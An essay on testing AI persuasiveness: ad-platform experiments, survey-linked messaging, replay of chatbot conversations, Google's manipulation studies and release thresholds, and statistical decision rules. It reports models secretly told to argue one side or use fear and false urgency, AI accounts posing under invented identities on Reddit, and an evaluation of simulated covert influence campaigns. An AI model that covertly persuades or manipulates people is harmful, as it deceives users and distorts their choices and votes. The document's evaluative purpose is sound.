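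Advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both versions the same target audience, budget, bids, schedule and placement, and by asking the platform to reach as many people as possible rather than seek clicks or sales. Burtch and colleagues found no statistical sign of imbalance between the audiences in 20 past tests with closely matched settings, or in a purpose-built test with 1.8 million showings. This evidence is encouraging but thin, and outsiders can check only age and gender. Burtch and colleagues suggest distrusting a test if any age or gender difference has a t-statistic above 1.5, but warn that passing this check doesn't guarantee balance on other traits.

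None of this matters to a campaign that only wants to know which advertisement will do better on the same platform with the same settings. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises such advertisers to keep using the standard tools. A developer who wants to know the effect of the message itself could randomly assign whole districts instead of individuals, a workaround that *Independently testing prosocial interventions* describes. This takes more people, because neighbours tend to have similar opinions. With 100 residents surveyed per district and a correlation of just 0.02 between neighbours' ratings, the developer would need about three times as many residents as with individual assignment.

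### AI-personalised advertisements on Meta

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written advertisements for a travel article on four British audiences. There were five versions for each audience: a picture without text, a generic text, and three texts tailored to the audience by adapting the tone, adding a theme or emphasising relevant parts of the article. Each version reached between 482 and 816 people. The table gives the percentage who liked, shared or otherwise engaged with each version.

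| Audience | No text | Generic | Tone | Added theme | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant overall effect, but the difference between any two versions has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. El Fraihi and colleagues also report that adapting the tone significantly reduced engagement among older adults. Their raw engagement rate with the adapted tone was 14 per cent, below the 19 per cent for the generic text but slightly above the 13 per cent for no text, so whether adapting the tone appears to reduce engagement depends on which of the two it is compared with.

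In this test, people were randomly assigned to be eligible for each version, but which of them saw it was not random, and El Fraihi and colleagues say the test was not a true randomised experiment. Their accompanying survey of 800 people also had no randomly assigned comparison, because everyone saw all four texts for their group and picked favourites. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic text, which had no clear advantage on the platform.

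The most informative part of the study measured the platform's behaviour instead of people's responses. The researchers ran 30 copies of each advertisement without specifying an audience, so Meta's software alone decided who saw them. Men made up 62.7 per cent of viewers when there was no text, but 54.4 per cent when the text had a tone meant for women. Emphasising what might interest young adults raised their share from 40.9 to 49.1 per cent. A tone meant for people over 55 instead cut their share from 14.1 to 8.1 per cent.

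The researchers did not randomise users, but they controlled the text and kept the other settings the same, so the text is the most likely cause of the shifts in who saw the advertisements. This is a serious problem for a test of tailoring because tailoring a text changes who sees it. Comparing clicks on tailored and generic advertisements therefore mixes the text's effect on readers with its effect on which readers the platform chooses.

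### Linking surveys to messages sent separately

The developer can avoid the platform's choices by recruiting people first and then sending messages to named individuals. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, recommend four practices for experiments of this kind: surveying people online, surveying them before the treatment, combining several questions into one outcome, and using a placebo. Each helps by itself, but combining at least two can make an experiment far cheaper. For the levy, the design could work like this:

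1. The developer invites people on the electoral register to join a paid series of surveys about local life. The first survey asks about the levy among many other subjects.
2. A computer randomly assigns the people who complete it to a levy message or a placebo. It assigns whole households, because couples may read each other's messages.
3. Two weeks later, a local transport group emails the messages. Neither the emails nor the sender's name mentions the surveys.
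4. The placebo group gets an email from the same sender with the same subject line, but the text is about something unrelated, such as lost property on buses.
5. A month later, the survey team invites everyone to the next survey about local life, which repeats the levy questions.

Separating the surveys from the messages makes it harder for people to guess that the researchers want them to support the levy. One pilot study in *Digital Media for Behavior Change* did this on Facebook, recruiting participants through a page called "Digital Media Experiment" and showing them anti-vaping advertisements from another called "Consumer Consciousness".

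The placebo identifies the people in the comparison group who would have read the levy message. Suppose a quarter of residents open the email and reading about the levy raises support by 5 points. The average effect across all residents is then 1.25 points, and detecting it would take about 2,260 residents per group, even with a first rating. With a placebo, the developer can limit the comparison to people who opened their email, which takes 141 openers, or about 560 residents, per group. The comparison is valid only if the levy and placebo emails look identical until someone opens them. A tailored subject line such as "Better buses to your hospital" would attract different readers, the same problem that arises on the advertising platforms.

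A tailored message could also reveal its connection to the first survey if it repeats what a resident wrote there. The safest solution is to tailor only to information that a real sender would have, such as age and neighbourhood. If the test has to use stated opinions, the developer can collect them several weeks before sending the messages and tell the model not to quote them. With enough recruits, the developer can also divide them between tailored, generic and shuffled messages.

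Only about one in 700 of the registered voters whom Velez and colleagues invited started the first survey. Democrats made up 51.5 per cent of the people they randomised, compared with 39.3 per cent of registered voters in the same states. Researchers who recruit from an official voter list can see such differences and adjust for them, but they cannot tell from the list how people who join studies differ from those who don't in their openness to persuasion.

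### Replaying logged conversations

An emailed message has a set subject, but whether a chatbot brings up the levy depends on what its users talk about. Conversation replay estimates how often it would. The developer gives the candidate model the opening messages of real conversations and counts how many of its replies, which no user sees, contain persuasive content.

Velez and colleagues used replay to develop their chatbot's hidden instructions. With the first draft, the chatbot raised basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when told to argue for it and 2 of 40 when told to argue against it. They then used software to revise a template shared by both instructions, scoring each version on how often the chatbot raised the subject, how natural it sounded and how evenly it treated the two sides. In a final check on 100 new opening messages, the chatbot raised basic income 30 per cent of the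 time when told to argue for it and 23 per cent when told to argue against it.

In live use, the rate was 3.4 per cent, roughly an eighth of the rate in the replay. The replayed messages came from a period when participants were doing paid tasks, including research on economic data, which may have given the chatbot more openings than ordinary use did. The replay also understated the imbalance between the two sides. In the first week, 29 per cent of people whose chatbot favoured basic income encountered the subject, compared with 16 per cent of those whose chatbot opposed it.

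Velez and colleagues replayed the first four turns of each participant's earlier conversations and counted how often the chatbot made its assigned case. This successfully predicted who would be most exposed to persuasion, but replay was less good at predicting the overall rate. A developer can therefore use replay to find the users and subjects with the most exposure, but needs a small live trial to estimate the overall rate.

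For that estimate, the developer should replay a random sample of ordinary conversations on all topics, with users' permission. Persuasive content may be so rare that an automated classifier's false alarms outnumber the real cases, so people should read the flagged replies and a sample of the rest. Replaying the same openings through the current public model would show whether the candidate model is more likely to produce political arguments unprompted.

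Replay becomes less realistic after the first reply, because the user's next logged message was a response to a different chatbot. It also can't show whether anyone would change their mind. Velez and colleagues tried to estimate how much users would like the replies by replaying 437 openings with an instruction to persuade openly. A model trained to predict people's preferences rated the original, subtler replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. That suggests open persuasion might put users off, although the ratings are predictions rather than measurements of users' reactions.

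### Consent, debriefing and harm

A secret experiment by University of Zurich researchers on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum came to light in 2025. Over about four months, their accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view, according to The Decoder. Besides a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, their invented identities included a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to society to justify breaking the forum's rules. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

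An ethics review did not prevent the secret AI experiment on Reddit. A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post (Ho, 2025) that a faculty committee had reviewed the project the year before. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee warned the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts involved and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

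Secrecy also weakened the evidence. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid posts from 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's repost of a 404 Media article, so some comments may have had few readers. The 137 deltas alone don't measure the comments' persuasive effect, because some users who awarded them might have changed their minds after reading other people's replies.

The forum's moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's use of an offline archive of the forum, which they considered acceptable. Archived posts are enough to test whether a model can write arguments that people rate highly, but not to measure its effect on live users. Researchers who need to measure that effect can ask users for consent without revealing the hypothesis. Velez and colleagues told participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive information, but not what it would be about. They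 also set up instant alerts for sensitive or unsafe conversations so that staff could step in.

In the levy experiment, the consent form could explain that participants may receive messages from other organisations about local issues, that some may try to persuade them, and that the researchers will link those messages to participants' survey answers. After the last survey, the developer should tell everyone which messages were part of the study, that an AI wrote them and what information it used. Participants should be able to withdraw their data. The messages should contain no invented facts or identities, and the debriefing should correct any errors that got through.

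El Fraihi and colleagues did not tell Meta users who saw their advertisements that an AI had written them. Meta offered no suitable label at the time, and a disclosure in the text could have affected the results. They justified the omission on the grounds that the subject was harmless and that they had checked every advertisement themselves. The same reasoning would not justify sending people undisclosed AI-written messages about a vote.

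A field experiment can also harm people who never joined it. If levy messages change the votes of 2 per cent of 1,000 recipients, those 20 votes could decide a close local ballot. The developer can choose a proposal that is not about to go to a vote, or keep the number of recipients well below the likely margin. Sending equal numbers of messages for and against the levy also helps, but their effects won't cancel out exactly if one side's arguments are stronger.

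### AI campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns were already using AI chatbots to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that could hold thousands of conversations a day, using material the campaign had approved. They recorded what voters cared about, and some tried to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat whose campaign used the texts, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but saw them as another way to make people feel heard.

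Unlike a survey experiment, such campaigns reach people who have not agreed to talk, use a channel that campaigns really use, and record who replies. But so few people reply that comparing everyone targeted with a control group is impractical. In the text campaign that Tadepalli described, 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied. If a conversation moves those who reply by 5 points, the average effect on everyone targeted is 0.085 points. If ratings vary as much as the levy ratings did and there is no first survey, detecting that effect would take about 1.4 million voters in each group.

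Randomising people after they reply solves most of this problem. Every voter gets the same opening text, such as a question about what matters most to them locally. The computer randomly assigns each person who replies to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 390 people in each group, which means sending about 46,000 opening texts. That rises to 92,000 if only half of those who reply answer a later survey. The analysis should include everyone assigned, even if they stop replying after one message. The result would apply only to people who answer campaign texts, but the reply rate would show how small a share of the electorate they are.

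The later survey should come from a separate organisation, as in the levy design. Official records can also show whether people voted, though not for whom. To test whether a new model is more persuasive than the one it already uses, a campaign could have the computer randomly assign some conversations to each model, giving both the same instructions and approved material.

If a campaign would have texted these voters anyway, sending some of them a neutral message instead doesn't persuade any additional people. But testing a more persuasive unreleased model could give one candidate an advantage before anyone knows how strong the model is. A developer could get similar evidence with less risk by working with a charity that texts its supporters about donations, and randomising which model continues the conversation after a supporter replies.

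## Turning the results into a release decision

After measuring a model's persuasive effect, a developer has to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add. It needs a rule for how much persuasion is acceptable, written before anyone sees the results. Google published both its evidence and its decision for Gemini 3 Pro, so outsiders can check how well the evidence supports the decision.

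Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) accompanied the model's release and describes a study of 610 people in the UK. Four months later, Akbulut and colleagues published nine studies of harmful manipulation, with a total of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. These are much better evidence about the model, but Google's published case for releasing it relied on the smaller, earlier study.

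### What the nine studies found

The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the policy studies, people considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

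Everyone first gave an answer on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one option. Another third talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one option. The rest talked with the same model, which was also secretly instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. People who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards had "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who started neutral or on the same side had "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement, for example from 60 to 80.

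Participants could then act on their final view by signing a petition or consulting an adviser, depending on the subject, and by giving up or risking part of their bonus. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented.

The studies report each result as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [share ÷ (1 − share)] with the model ÷ [share ÷ (1 − share)] with the cards

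The table gives the results when the model was instructed to manipulate. A value of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |

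The 95 per cent interval excludes 1 for seven of the twelve results. The exceptions are donations in policy, asking for advice in finance, and every health result except flipped beliefs.

A release report should give shares alongside odds ratios, because readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of shares. In finance, 49 per cent of people strengthened their belief after talking with the model, compared with 17 per cent after reading the cards. The first share is 2.9 times the second, but the odds ratio is 4.76. For the petition, 40 per cent of people signed after talking with the model and 34 per cent after reading the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 1.34.

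Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons of how often people changed their beliefs or acted. These comparisons pooled the chat groups with the flip-card group, so they don't show whether the model's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller in India. That advantage may have differed, which is a reason not to rely on British participants alone when releasing a model worldwide.

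### More manipulative tactics without a clear gain

An automated judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was only told which side to argue for. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between these two groups.

The tactics could still have had a moderate effect. Among people who started on the other side, 49 per cent flipped with the manipulative instruction and 46 per cent without it. The interval around that difference runs from about −3 to 9 percentage points. The instructions also differed in that the researchers told the model in the second group not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

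Across the three subjects, the manipulative instruction made a significant difference to three of the twelve outcomes. All three were in finance or health, where the researchers did not count tactics because they had validated the judge only on policy conversations. So the studies cannot show whether the stronger effects came with a higher rate of tactics.

Counts of tactics are also hard to compare between tests. The judge agreed with expert labels on 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human labels on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include difficult cases. When simulated people replaced the human participants, the share of replies containing a tactic rose to 64.5 per cent with the manipulative instruction and 22.3 per cent without it. If a developer tested an old model on real people and a new one on simulated people, the rate could rise sharply just because the test had changed.

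### How a stronger baseline lowers the score

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health. That is true relative to the flip cards, but the cards were much more persuasive in health than in finance. The first two rows of this table show the actual results for strengthened belief, and the last two swap the health and finance baselines.

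| Conversation | Flip cards | Share with model | Share with cards | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Finance | 49% | 17% | 4.76 |
| Health | Health | 59% | 58% | 1.04 |
| Finance | Health | 49% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Health | Finance | 59% | 17% | 7.03 |

Nobody ran the last two comparisons, and they would make little sense as experiments, but they show that the difference between 4.76 and 1.04 comes from the cards. The conversation strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of people in health than in finance.

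Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. Another possible explanation is that the model was weaker in health, since people there rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive, and the odds ratio can't separate the two.

A developer could make its model look safer by writing better cards. Suppose half the levy residents change their minds after talking with the model. If 20 per cent change their minds after reading the cards, the odds ratio is 4.0. If better cards raise that to 40 per cent, the odds ratio falls to 1.5, although the model is as persuasive as before. The developer should therefore use the same cards for every model it tests, and include a group that reads an unrelated text so that it can also report the model's whole effect.

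### Critical capability levels and alert thresholds

Google bases its release decisions on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This comparison explains the choice of flip cards as the baseline.

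Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to identify models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. In the 2025 report, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation and was not near the alert threshold. The model was more persuasive than the cards on most measures but showed "no significant uplift versus prior models". Google gave no number for the manipulation threshold, so readers can't judge how close the model came to it.

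The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still calls the manipulation level exploratory. It adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some other risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation. The framework therefore has no formal level below the critical one for a model that is moderately good at manipulation.

If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, which will usually include safeguards. If Google judges that the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can change the threshold instead. Google needs a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, before it publicly releases a model that has reached the critical level.

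When weighing the remaining risk, Google can consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm one more model would add. But if every developer reasoned this way, models across the industry could become steadily more persuasive without any single release seeming to matter.

Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version's abilities have grown enough to undermine the original case for release. It judges this partly from general benchmarks, which could miss a change in persuasiveness like the one between two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 political experiments. A small persuasion experiment on each new version would check for such changes more directly. Automated tests could replace that experiment only after the developer had validated them against human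 results.

The published evidence also leaves out much of what a developer would want to know about tailored messages. Akbulut and colleagues did not test highly personalised manipulation or the use of a model to write material for someone else's influence campaign. King says Google plans to study audio, video and images, AI agents, and conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

### Why "no significant uplift" does not mean no uplift

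Suppose the levy developer compares a new model with the one it already offers. Residents who read the new model's messages end 1 point more supportive than those who read the old model's, with a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 3.4. The difference is not statistically significant, but the new model could still be more persuasive by over 3 points. For comparison, the whole effect of the levy messages in the first experiment was 5 points.

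The Gemini comparison had the same problem. The released results compare 421 people who talked with a chatbot with 189 who read the cards. Even if 421 people had talked with each of the two Gemini models, the difference between two shares near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the 421 were split evenly between the models, the margin would be about 10 points. It would be wider for each belief outcome, because each one covers only people who started on a particular side.

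A rule that allows release whenever the increase is not significant also rewards small studies. With 50 residents per model, the standard error in the levy comparison would be 3 points, so the observed increase in persuasiveness would have to be almost 6 points to be significant. Running a smaller study would save the developer money and make release more likely.

### Testing against a margin

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the developer chooses a margin, which is the largest increase in persuasion it would accept. It then has to show that the increase is smaller than this. A full equivalence test rules out large differences in both directions, but a safety decision needs only the upper side, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. At the usual 5 per cent level, the model passes if:

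estimated increase + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Suppose the developer sets a margin of 2 points. These two studies estimate the same increase but lead to different decisions:

| | Residents per model | Estimated increase | Standard error | Significant increase? | Upper limit | Below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small study | 310 | 1.0 | 1.2 | No | 3.0 | Not shown |
| Large study | 2,800 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes | 1.7 | Yes |

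Under the "no significant uplift" rule, the developer would release the model after the small study and hold it back after the large one. Under the margin rule, the developer would release it after the large study, because the results make an increase of more than 2 points unlikely. The small study is inconclusive under this rule, so the developer would have to recruit more people, add safeguards or delay. The developer should state in the plan, in advance, which of these it will do.

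For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the number of people needed is:

n per model = 12.4 × variance × (1 − r²) ÷ (margin − true increase)²

With the levy figures (a variance of 625 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings), this comes to about 700 residents per model if the new model is no more persuasive than the old one, and about 1,240 if it is half a point more persuasive. Halving the margin to 1 point raises the 700 to about 2,800.

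Careless experiments are more dangerous with this test. If participants skim the messages or let AI agents answer for them, both models will appear to have little effect, and the difference between them will shrink towards zero. In an ordinary test, this makes an effect harder to find, but here it helps the new model pass. Asking participants for a first rating can also shrink the effects. If it shrinks them by a fifth, a true increase of 2.4 points will appear as 1.9 and fall below the margin.

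To guard against this, the developer should include a comparison where it already expects a clear effect. If the old model's messages again raise support by about 5 points compared with an unrelated text, the experiment can detect persuasion, and a small difference between the models is believable. If the old model now appears to have no effect, the developer should discard the comparison between the models. Google's study had such a check, since both Gemini models outperformed the cards on most measures.

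If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor, small increases in persuasiveness can add up. With a margin of 2 points, four releases in a row could each pass while being 1.5 points more persuasive than the last, making the fifth model 6 points more persuasive than the first. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each model with one fixed reference, such as the first model or the flip cards, and setting a second margin for the total increase.

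### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine how much extra persuasion is acceptable. The developer has to start from the harm it wants to prevent and work back:

margin among recipients = largest acceptable average shift in the whole target group ÷ share who receive the message

Suppose the developer decides that a new model should not let a campaign shift average support in the town by more than an extra 0.2 points. If one resident in ten would open the message, the margin among readers is 2 points. If a chatbot could instead bring up the levy with half the town's residents, the margin falls to 0.4 points, and the test needs about 17,400 residents per model.

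The calculation assumes that messages work as well in everyday life as in a survey, which probably overstates the danger in most cases. It is harder to choose a cautious assumption about reach, because a developer often does not know how people will use a model. The developer should calculate the margin for the widest use it intends to allow. If it cannot run an experiment large enough for that, it can restrict the use, for example by blocking mass political messaging, and test whether the restriction works.

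An average can also hide a small group of people whom the model affects strongly. These people may matter more than the average when the concern is fraud or medical advice, so the developer should then set a separate margin for the share of people who change a lot. Actions also need their own margin, since a model that passes the test for attitudes could still fail the one for petition signatures.

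The developer should name the outcomes in advance and require the model to pass on all of them. This does not increase the risk of wrongly clearing the model, although it makes an inconclusive result more likely. Searching many outcomes for one significant effect, by contrast, increases the risk of a false alarm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, the abilities it measures against set thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, November 2026) lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI can still study persuasion or forbid particular uses, but it has no persuasion threshold for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

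OpenAI does test for some related behaviour. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its October card for two other models, includes a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Such tests measure how likely a model is to deceive users, not how effectively it can persuade them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes an evaluation that scores how well a model plans and carries out a simulated covert influence campaign. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of an earlier version of the evaluation, the model works with imitation social media platforms that have moderators and opponents, and one scenario is a campaign to discourage people from voting.

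Anthropic ran this test on a "helpful-only" variant, which has less of the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 but not quite as well as Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model.

Testing such a variant shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. If the evaluator tested only the public version and it refused, a low score would not show what someone could achieve by getting round the refusals. The developer still has to test the public version. By these measures, Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and gave harmless responses less reliably in conversations about influence operations.

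Google's test measures how far a conversation changes the people who have it, but it provides the audience, so the model doesn't have to reach one. Anthropic's test measures whether a model can organise a campaign to reach an audience, but the audience is simulated, so the test can't show whether anyone would change their mind. A model could be good at changing people's minds in conversation and bad at organising a campaign, or the reverse. Neither test measures the benefit of tailoring.

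### What EU law requires

Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when those practices cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Developers who sign it agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation from their most advanced models. The Code also defines this risk mainly by its outcomes.

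A persuasion experiment can supply only part of the evidence for a release decision, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to their participants. The finance studies by Akbulut and colleagues showed that a model could change how people divided a hypothetical sum and get more of them to stake a small bonus. To argue that the same ability would or would not lead to significant losses, a developer also needs evidence about who would use the model, how many people they would reach and how much those people could lose.

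Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also count manipulative tactics before release, since an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. That is a good reason to reduce such attempts, but a low count would not show that harmful outcomes are unlikely. In their own policy studies, outcomes did not clearly differ even when the rate of manipulative tactics was more than three times as high.

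Small effects can matter legally and ethically if they add up. Akbulut and colleagues note that slight harm to individuals may amount to serious harm across a society. A developer should therefore report the size of an effect and the number of people it could reach, even if the effect on each person seems too small to count as significant harm.

### A template for reporting the result

The same result can support different claims depending on who took part and what they saw. The table lists what a release report should include, using Google's 2025 study and an invented levy test as examples. The levy test includes a group that reads unrelated text, to confirm that the experiment can detect persuasion.

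| Item | Gemini 3 Pro release study | Levy test |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 610 adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific | 2,100 adults from the town's electoral register, 700 per group |
| Comparator | One-sided flip cards, and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The current public model, and an unrelated text |
| Elicitation effort | An instruction to persuade, with manipulative tactics the model could choose to use | An instruction to persuade, the best of ten prompts from a pilot, and each resident's age, usual transport and main objection |
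| Outcome | Change in opinion, and willingness to donate or sign a petition | Support for the levy from 0 to 100, right after reading |
| Exposure assumptions | Everyone in the chat groups talks with the model | One resident in ten opens the message |
| Decision rule | An alert threshold with no published number | The increase over the current model must be below 2 points |
| Result | Better than the cards on most measures, and no significant difference between the models | An increase of 0.3 points, with an upper limit of 1.6 |
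| Claim supported | The model could persuade British adults more than the cards did | The new model's tailored levy messages are less than 2 points more persuasive than the current model's |
| Claim not supported | The model is no more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro | The new model is equally safe on other issues, in long conversations or with users' chat histories |

The report should describe the elicitation effort in particular detail, because someone who wants to misuse a model may work harder than the evaluator did. It should give the number of prompts tried, any extra training, the information the model had about each person, and whether its refusals were switched off. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it should also test a version trained to persuade, since anyone who downloads the weights could make one.

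The developer should update the template whenever an entry stops being true. For example, if the developer later gives the levy model access to users' chat histories, the 1.6-point limit no longer applies to the product people are using, and the developer has to rerun the comparison before relying on that limit.
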